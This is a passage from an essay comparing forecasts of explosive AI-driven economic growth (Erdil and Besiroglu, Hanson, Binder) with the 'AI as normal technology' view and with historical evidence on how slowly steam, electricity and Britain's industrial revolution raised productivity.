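The formula also assumes that hardly anything wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI workers and other capital lost 30% of their value every year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output. If it saved only 20%, there would be no growth, because all the investment would go on replacements. Their cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, so 30% is more realistic than zero for chips. Factories last much longer, so the real requirement is somewhere between 20% and 40%.

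Demand might also limit growth. When a population doubles, the new people consume what they produce, but if AI doubled the workforce, the same number of people would have to find a use for twice as much output. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people in their own country would multiply output many times over without any new technology. They still think this objection would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI couldn't also speed up research.

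### Hanson's earlier model

The economist Robin Hanson had found a similar jump more than twenty years earlier. He circulated a first version of his model in 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and developed it in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He assumed that doubling every input would less than double output, which makes fast growth harder to get.

In Hanson's example, human labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, computers have 0.02, and other capital has 0.5. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. The price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. When machines become able to do human jobs, labour's weight moves over to computers, which then have 0.27. The growth rates before and after are:

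before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. If people insist on human service for some jobs, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

Most of the jump comes from the falling price of computers. If prices halved every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth would be 37%. If prices stopped falling, it would be 4.3%, the same as before. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% even with constant prices, but they assume that doubling all the inputs doubles output. The two models reach about the same growth rate through different assumptions, which is some reason to take that rate seriously, although both assume machines that can do almost any job.

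Hanson also found that wages would fall as fast as computer prices unless people placed a special value on human work. People who owned capital could still become much richer. In his later IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected the transition to be more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

### Robots that build robots

None of these models describes how an economy would physically produce so much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that faster research would probably also lead to explosive industrial expansion. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving has estimated how fast that expansion could be. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that robots would then make more robots and the factories, power stations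 and mines they need.

Binder starts from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each one holds. He uses both sets of tables to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work and nobody invented anything. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included.

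Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. More factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. In Binder's fully automated economy, the return on another factory stays high, so factory owners reinvest. Even if they reinvested only half of the output, output would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of consumer goods.

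Binder finds that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect the result, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's model it cuts growth from 30% to 6%. The results differ because of how the models treat labour. In Erdil and Besiroglu's, extra workers are always useful, and the fastest-growing economy spends 70% of its investment on robots and chips whatever they cost. In Binder's, each industry needs a fixed number of workers for a given output, so robots and chips are only a small part of what the economy must build. The high cost of AI workers is therefore a weaker objection to rapid industrial growth than Erdil and Besiroglu's formula suggests.

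Annual doubling is the maximum rate, and Binder expects growth to be much slower in the first years. Factories would have to compete for scarce machine tools and construction workers, and prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year on a similar schedule. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times larger, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

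Production across all types of robot now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The supply of precision gears limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, and production can't rise much above the trend until new factories open. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise with demand, but manufacturers would have to raise it fortyfold to make 20 million humanoids a year.

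Binder also measures physical quantities, not GDP. If machines made goods a hundred times more plentiful, goods would become very cheap, and each would add less to GDP. So his estimate can't be compared directly with the threshold of 30% growth in world output. He considers physical output more important because it determines how many houses or weapons a country can build. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder says he expects output to double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

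### Why computers and electricity didn't do this

Since the late nineteenth century, rich countries have adopted electricity, cars, aircraft and computers, and income per person in the leading economies has kept growing by about 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that, given this record, a typical new technology is unlikely to cause explosive growth. They wouldn't expect it even from cheap fusion power.

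They make an exception for AI because earlier technologies replaced workers only in particular tasks, and the economy still needed people for the rest. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese a thousand times faster but a person still has to put the sandwiches together, the number of sandwiches depends on how fast that person works. Something similar happened across the economy when machines took over most farm work. Food became cheap, and growth came to depend on other industries. Aghion, Jones and Jones likewise argue that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good AI becomes at everything else.

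This answers the objection only for AI that replaces nearly all human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore also calculate the effect of partial automation. Suppose AI automates 90% of tasks and makes them almost free, while people do the remaining 10%. Under a middling assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, output rises a hundredfold. One factor of ten comes from everyone moving into the remaining tasks, and the other from the abundance of what the automated tasks produce.

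A hundredfold rise in output within ten years would mean growth of 58% a year, though growth would return to normal afterwards. Spread over 80 years, the same rise would mean only 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than their other two, partly because it assumes unlimited AI labour. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American workforce.

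### Probabilities and surveys

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied the probability that AI able to replace people very effectively in both producing goods and research arrives in time (more than 30%) by the probability that it then causes explosive growth (more than a third). His personal estimate of explosive growth by 2100 was about 30%. (Erdil and Besiroglu report the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson had already allowed for the possibility that such AI never arrives.) Without such AI, he leaned towards expecting growth to slow.

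Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. In their introduction, they put the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, but in their conclusion they give even odds of explosive growth only on the condition that AI can do nearly all human work. The conditional claim is weaker because it leaves open whether such AI will exist. They defend it more fully, and consider any conditional probability below 20% unreasonably low.

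Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth even odds, although they judge each of nine objections, including regulation and slow automation, "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it. These judgments are compatible. If the objections were independent and each had a 7% chance of being right, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the objections are correlated, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

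Much of this work comes from one small circle. Davidson wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, which also funded Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, and Binder works for the same organisation, which has since been renamed. Economists outside that circle have generally expected much slower growth. In an older survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey didn't ask about advanced AI, and Davidson suspected the answers might have been different if it had.

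Between October 2025 and February 2026, a more recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), asked for forecasts of the American economy. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In every group, the median participant expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%. The standard forecasts used for comparison were 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

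The participants also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the survey, reports that economists gave this scenario a probability of 14%. If it happened, experts expected growth of around 4% a year and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. That growth rate would be about twice the standard forecasts, a big change but far short of a tenfold rise.

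Other forecasts vary even more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios. In one, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. In another, growth rises to 18%. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could add a total of 7% to world output over ten years, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates total about 1.25%.

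Much of this disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Binder complains that a widely cited estimate of about 1% over a decade essentially assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023. We can't use such an estimate to predict what would happen if AI replaced nearly all labour, or use Erdil and Besiroglu's models to establish that it will. The survey's rapid scenario comes closer to testing the growth models directly, but it specifies "many" tasks rather than nearly all, so an economist could consistently forecast 4% growth in that scenario and 30% under complete automation.

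## The case for change over decades, as with steam and electricity

Models of explosive growth assume that AI will be able to replace nearly all workers and that firms will then adopt it quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that its economic effects will take decades to arrive however fast the technology improves.

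Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they expect it to change the meaning of work about as thoroughly as industrialisation did, when most jobs stopped being manual labour. They think people's work will increasingly consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if systems much like artificial general intelligence take over a large part of human work within a few decades. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns the size of the change, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasts in the previous sections mostly about its speed.

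### From methods to economic effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications that companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, they divide adoption in two. People first learn to use a product, and then organisations, laws and norms change around it. Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gave an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

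| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps its users | Unreliability, and the last steps from model to product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
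| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research has a herding problem, and point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades. But methods matter least to their argument, since they say their conclusion would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

Applications are harder because a model that can do something may not do it reliably. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. AI also has trouble learning from practice when mistakes can cause serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. This took over two decades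 because developers could safely expand the driving only a little at a time.

Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI may have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. Slow adoption would then slow the development of applications too, because the AI would get less practice.

### Why safety-critical uses are slowest

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors can ruin or end lives. They had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

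They attribute much of this lag to safety concerns, because nobody can test a complex model under all the conditions it will meet. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration exist partly to catch such mistakes, and their checks take time.

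Safety may not fully explain why agencies still use old techniques. If newer methods predict crime or child abuse hardly any better, agencies have little reason to switch. Radiology is a clearer case of delay. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasts now show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because radiologists still beat AI at any particular skill.

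### How long steam took

The best measurements of how long a general-purpose technology takes to raise productivity come from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. His *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam added each year to the growth of British labour productivity, or output per worker. It counts both the additional engines and the falling cost of their power.

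Between 1850 and 1870, for example, income from stationary steam engines was 1.2% of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. The extra engines therefore added 1.2% of 5.2%, or 0.06 percentage points a year, to growth. Cheaper power added another 0.06 points, and railways, which ran entirely on steam, added 0.26. The total of 0.38 points a year was steam's largest contribution in any period.

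Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, had made similar estimates for electricity in the United States. The table combines estimates from both papers. Information technology here means computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
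| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 alone | 0.98 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam hardly affected growth for the next sixty years. In the published version of *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) puts steam's peak contribution to growth about a century after Watt's invention. The working paper gives a lag of about 80 years, which is the time from the patent to the start of the period when steam contributed most.

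The figures for the three technologies are only roughly comparable. Only those for electricity include an estimate of what factories gained by reorganising, which makes up 0.7 of the 0.98 points in the 1920s. The figures for information technology use price indices that adjust for quality. Crafts estimates that this adds nearly 0.2 points, and that without it the contribution of information technology before 1995 would be about the same as that of electricity in 1899–1929. Steam's contribution is the smallest either way. Even if he credited it with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron, its contribution up to 1860 would still be smaller than that of information technology before 1995.

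Crafts's explanation for the delay is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it rests on the cost of steam power rather than on users being slow to adapt. For decades, steam was too expensive for most users. According to Crafts, a horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830, when British industry still got as much power from water as from steam. A mill owner who kept his water wheel in 1820 was often choosing the cheaper source of power. High-pressure engines used less than half as much coal as Watt's, but they needed better boilers, which didn't arrive until the 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost was down to £8.

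Steam was held up mainly at the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, the technology itself, so its eighty years are weak evidence that a technology will spread slowly once it is good and cheap. AI is also getting better and cheaper much faster than steam engines did. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) criticizes comparisons with steam or electricity in general for conveying the size of a change without isolating the technical and social properties they depend on.

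Railways also show that heavy investment can shorten the lag between a new technology and its effect on productivity. The first major line opened in 1830, and Crafts estimates that railways were already adding 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1830 and 1850. By 1855, Britain had built railways worth 30% of its annual output.

### Rebuilding factories for electricity

Electricity is a better precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because much of the delay came after electric motors worked well. They rely on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity's effect did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882.

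A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts through the building. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. Many owners began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and leaving everything else in place. *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on general-purpose technologies and military strength, notes that this saved very little energy. The main gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. Machines no longer had to stand in line with a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work.

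That meant redesigning the building and the jobs in it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that workers gained autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently, and that firms learned to make these changes only by experimenting across many industries.

Figures that Crafts collected show that TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the 1920s. David and his colleague Gavin Wright compared industries and found that TFP growth rose most where unit drive had spread furthest. They credited unit drive with 2.4 percentage points of annual growth, about half of the acceleration.

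Crafts's growth rates also imply that electric horsepower in factories rose about 32-fold between 1899 and 1919, then roughly doubled in the 1920s, so almost half of the 1929 capacity was in place before productivity took off. This is good evidence that firms can buy a lot of a new technology and gain little from it until they reorganise. But it doesn't explain the other half of the acceleration, and a comparison between industries can't rule out that the best-run industries adopted unit drive but improved for other reasons.

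### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Only some useful inventions have effects that build up over decades. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI that produces text, images or code is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were installing it. Afterwards, output per hour stayed permanently higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo kept improving and prompted further inventions, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive, which can also raise growth for a long time.

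*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026) concludes that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. It cites inventions that build on generative AI, such as coding agents, and continuing improvement in the hardware. In 2007 a $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024 a $299 chip could do 15 trillion, so a dollar bought nearly 60 times as much computing power.

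Their evidence for the microscope is thinner. It includes patents, heavy use of AI by scientists, and the roughly 60 listed companies a quarter that have mentioned AI in connection with research since 2023. This shows that researchers use AI, but not that they discover things faster. Baily and colleagues leave open whether AI saves time even on writing, once someone has checked the result. If AI turns out to be a powerful microscope, it would increase research effort as MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires.

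Baily and colleagues expect a notable rise in productivity but think its size and timing are very uncertain. One reason is that firms may not reorganise. Earlier forms of AI spread mostly among companies that had been digital since their founding and had less to change. Another is that information technology was slow to raise productivity. Engineers had invented the transistor and worked out the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, about fifty years before the surge in productivity that economists attribute to the technology. Baily and colleagues also point out that recent productivity growth already includes the gains from earlier digital technology, and that those gains may be fading. Generative AI would have to match the gains from the previous generation of machine learning just to keep productivity growth at its current rate.

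### Does AI spread faster?

The lag before the largest gains was about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 50 for computing, so it hasn't become steadily shorter. But Crafts thinks information technology affected growth quite quickly, since by 1974–1990 it was already adding more to growth each year than steam ever had. He finds it more puzzling that economists expected so much of computers so soon.

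AI also doesn't need a new delivery system. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that the agricultural and industrial revolutions each began in one sector and a few places, whereas AI is entering nearly every industry at once through existing digital networks. A firm adopting electric power in 1900 needed wires and motors, while using a language model mostly takes an internet connection. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market generative AI product, 40% of American adults had used the technology, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years.

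Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these figures count people who have tried AI, however little they use it. The same survey implied that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers were also expensive, so buyers probably meant to use them. Allowing for this, Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer. Use has since grown, though Baily and colleagues report that only 13% of American workers used AI every day at the end of 2025.

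In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to find uses for it and change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

Later events partly undermine this example. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose automatically between quick answers and reasoning, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that the use of reasoning then rose dramatically. This change to the product removed most of the obstacle at once, and people had to learn almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

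### If AI can do the reorganising

Engineers and managers had to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors by trial and error, firm by firm, and then retrain the workforce. AI able to do the jobs of engineers and managers could do much of this work itself. It could study a business, plan the changes, write the software and take over many of the new jobs, and copies of the AI could share what they learned.

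AI might spread quickly even if existing firms were slow to change. If entrepreneurs could build companies around AI from the start, those companies could take customers from competitors that were still reorganising. Electricity spread slowly because people took a long time to learn and coordinate, so it would be a poor guide to a technology that could replace them in that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They therefore give little attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, although Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers it central to the disagreement. They point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. In law and scientific research, they argue, competition can cancel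 out the gains. For example, if AI helps both sides of a lawsuit write twice as many documents, neither side is better off.

Knowledge can also require experiments on people or institutions, as in drug testing and economic policy. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly expand the number of such experiments.

Some of these limits are harder to remove than others. A long-term drug trial takes years even if AI designed the drug in an afternoon. Unwritten knowledge is a weaker barrier, because AI working inside a company could pick it up as a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each organisation may have to do its own learning. This matters less if AI labour is plentiful, because a thousand companies could then learn at the same time, and the total delay would be about as long as one company takes.

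Other limits depend on political choices. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, and say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. Governments could keep strict rules for medicine or aviation for as long as they wanted, but could also relax them to keep up with other countries. Software, advertising and design have few such rules. The case for decades of delay is therefore strongest for hospitals and courts, and much weaker for work that people do entirely on computers.

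In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement is achieved. If they are wrong, they expect all their conclusions to be wrong, because they all rest on the same account of how technology affects society.

### Evidence against each side

Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They also say that a breakthrough shouldn't count against their view. This is consistent, but it means that their view can be tested only by how people use AI, rather than by how well new models perform, and that evidence arrives late.

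Narayanan and Kapoor are developing a project to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and they accept that reaching those thresholds would make their argument much harder to defend. Suppose agents could do nearly all of an accountant's work cheaply and reliably. If most accounting firms reorganised or lost their clients to AI-run competitors within three or four years, the expectation of slow change would look wrong, at least for office work. Equally fast change in hospitals would be stronger evidence against it, since they expect the longest delays there. But if the law allowed firms to use the agents and most accountants were still working in much the same way ten years later, it would be hard to maintain that capable AI removes the delays seen with earlier technologies.

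In Crafts's figures, steam, electricity and information technology each added at most about 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, even in their best periods, which came decades after their invention. If AI added three points a year by the early 2030s, it would be spreading faster and contributing more than any of them did. Experts forecast 4% growth if AI progresses rapidly, about two points above the standard forecasts. That increase would be similar to information technology's contribution in the late 1990s. Ordinary growth in 2030 would be weaker evidence against the faster forecasts, because most of them depend on AI that can replace researchers or nearly all workers, and such AI might not exist by then.

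## How fast the industrial revolution was

Hassabis's "ten times faster" is a comparison with the industrial revolution, which was slower than most people imagine. Economic historians have cut their estimates of British growth considerably since the 1960s. In most recent estimates, productivity grew by about half a percent a year or less until the 1830s, when Britain already had factories and its first railways.

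### From a take-off to a slow acceleration

The older view of the industrial revolution comes from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 history of British growth. Accounts based on their figures had output growth jumping from about 1% a year in the late eighteenth century to 2.7% in the early nineteenth. This fitted the economist Walt Rostow's idea of a "take-off", in which an economy goes from near stagnation to sustained growth within a few decades.

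In the 1980s Crafts and another economic historian, Knick Harley, argued that growth had been much slower. Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to convert incomes in pounds into real output, which exaggerated growth after 1800. An older index of industrial output was also flawed because it gave industries without records the average growth rate of those with records, which doubled the weight of cotton and iron. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%.

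The economic historian Stephen Broadberry credits Crafts's 1985 book with showing that the industrial revolution was more gradual than people had believed. In 2015 Broadberry and four colleagues published annual estimates of British output that broadly confirmed this. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) compares growth accounts from the early 1980s with accounts that use the new data. All the figures are percentages per year.

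| Estimates | Period | Output | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| | 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| | 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| New data | 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| | 1760–1780 | 0.85 | –0.01 | 0.05 |
| | 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| | 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| | 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| | 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

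The largest revision is to the first three decades of the nineteenth century, where estimated TFP growth falls from 1.3% a year to 0.19%. The revised estimates show output growth rising in steps over more than a century, with no sudden jump. TFP grows fastest after 1856, when the period historians usually call the industrial revolution was over.

The figures depend on the method. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, treated land as a separate input and got TFP growth of 0.38% a year for 1800–1830 and 0.64% for 1830–1860. Calculating it from the growth of wages, profits and rents should in principle give the same answer, but he got 0.54% and 0.83%. The data are clearly rough, but all four figures are well below the old estimate of 1.3% for the early nineteenth century.

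Some revisions have raised estimates of productivity growth. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts used new evidence that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than scholars had assumed. Industry therefore added fewer workers afterwards, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than he and others thought in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers claimed. The Economics Observatory still describes a "take-off" in productivity from about 1820, but with trend growth peaking at only 1.25% a year in the mid-nineteenth century. In a later review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts still described a gradual acceleration.

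These famous inventions did little for national productivity partly because they affected a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers. If productivity in those industries had grown by 3% a year and hadn't grown at all elsewhere, national productivity would have grown by about 0.4% a year. Farming and most services changed much less, and steam added almost nothing until the 1830s, as described in the previous section.

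### Inferring productivity from wages and population

Growth accounts need figures for output and capital, which historians piece together from incomplete records. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) instead estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 mainly from wages and population, which are unusually well recorded for so long a period.

Their method relies on the fact that England had a fixed amount of land. When the population grew, more people had to work the same fields, each additional worker added less, and wages fell. In the simplest version of their model:

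wage = (1 − α) × *A* × (*Z*/*L*)^α

*A* is productivity, *Z* is land and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how much crowding on the land lowers wages. If productivity doesn't change, wages can rise only when the population falls.

English history up to 1630 looks very much like this. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until in 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, the population could grow without wages falling as they had before, which in the model means that productivity was rising.

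To estimate α, Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death of 1348, which killed so many people that its effect on wages probably outweighed all others. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. This gave an α of 0.7, which means that halving the workforce raises wages by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by the same factor.

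The calculation becomes harder once coal replaces energy from the land, which had come from firewood and from food for people and draught animals. England and Wales used 11 times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and nearly all of the increase came from coal. As production came to depend less on land, population growth lowered wages less. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore let the importance of land change after 1760, and estimated from data on rents and capital that it had fallen by about half by 1860.

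This adjustment makes a large difference. If the population doubles while wages stay constant, productivity must have risen by 62% if α is 0.7, but by only 27% if α is 0.35. In the simplest model, productivity grows by 19% a decade after 1810. Including capital reduces this to 16%, and allowing for the declining importance of land reduces it to 5%.

In their published estimates, productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The 5% figure has a statistical range of 3% to 8% and is equivalent to about 0.49% a year. Crafts's 2019 figures average about 0.42% a year over the same fifty years. The two methods are very different, so their similar results are good evidence that productivity grew slowly.

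However, Bouscasse and colleagues circulated a draft in June 2021 with figures for the industrial period that were more than three times as high, which they had revised by March 2023.

| Version | Growth from 1600 | Growth during industrialisation | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% a decade to 1810 | 18% a decade after 1810 | 440% higher |
| March 2023 | 3% a decade to 1760 | 6% a decade, 1770–1860 | 130% higher |
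| Final version | 2% a decade to 1800 | 5% a decade, 1810–1860 | 96% higher |

The 2021 version of "When Did Growth Begin?" described its results as closer to Deane and Cole's view of a fast industrial revolution than to Crafts and Harley's view of a gradual one. In the 2023 version, most of the acceleration in productivity growth was gone, mainly because the model now allowed for the declining importance of land. The data on England's wages and population had not changed.

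Bouscasse and colleagues accept that a model's level of detail determines whether reduced dependence on land counts as higher productivity. Someone who thinks the switch from muscle and firewood to coal was the central change of the industrial revolution could reasonably prefer the 16% figure.

Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, asks whether it is anachronistic to assume competitive markets in this period. If landowners could force people to work for less than they produced, wages would be a poor guide to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues answer that this wouldn't affect their estimates of productivity growth if employers always underpaid by the same proportion. If underpayment gradually declined, some of the apparent productivity growth would instead be wages moving closer to what workers produced, but they think this change was probably slow enough to make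 little difference.

### What "ten times faster" amounts to

Ten times 0.49% is 4.9% a year. This is growth in TFP, whereas explosive growth refers to output. Output would grow faster than TFP because higher productivity also leads to more investment. If capital earns 40% of income, TFP growth of 4.9% a year would eventually raise output per worker by about 8% a year (4.9 divided by 0.6). That would be extraordinary, but only about a quarter of the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

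By this measure, the industrial revolution was also slower than ordinary modern growth. Ten times its rate would be 4.9% a year, about four times the current TFP growth of 1.25% a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation starts from. British TFP grew by 2.44% a year between 1950 and 1973, half of that 4.9%.

The 2021 draft estimated growth of 18% a decade, or about 1.7% a year. Ten times that is 17% a year, more than three times the growth that the same sentence about AI implies with the published figures.

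"Ten times faster" could also mean fitting the changes of 1760 to 1860 into ten years. If productivity grew by 2% a decade for the first fifty years and 5% a decade for the next fifty, it rose by 41% over the century. The same rise in ten years would require growth of 3.5% a year. This is less than 4.9%, which is ten times the annual rate after 1810, because it also counts the slower decades before then.

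The choice between productivity and output matters even more. The next table applies both calculations to Crafts's 2019 estimates.

| Measure | Actual growth, 1830–1856 (% a year) | Ten times that rate (% a year) | Rate needed to fit 1760–1860 into ten years (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.46 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Output per hour worked | 1.11 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Total output | 2.36 | 24 | 18 |

Total output grew much faster than productivity because Britain had more workers and capital each decade. Output rose about fivefold between 1760 and 1860, but output per hour rose by only about 70%. The bottom row is therefore the right comparison for models of explosive growth, in which AI greatly increases the supply of labour, but not for claims about how fast technology will improve.

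None of these figures reaches 30%, but one way to get there is to include everything that industrialisation led to later. On Crafts's figures, British output per hour rose at least 18-fold between 1760 and 2016, not counting 24 years around the two world wars that his periods don't cover. An 18-fold rise in ten years would require growth of about 34% a year. But most of the increase happened after 1860, so using it means comparing AI with two and a half centuries of economic growth.

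A claim of a tenfold speed-up is therefore dramatic only if the baseline is larger than productivity growth during Britain's industrialisation. The baseline could be today's rate of progress, growth in total output, or productivity growth that includes the later gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade" uses today's rate. It would multiply TFP by about 3.5, which is much more demanding than the 1.4 needed for an industrial revolution in a decade.

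### A new method of invention

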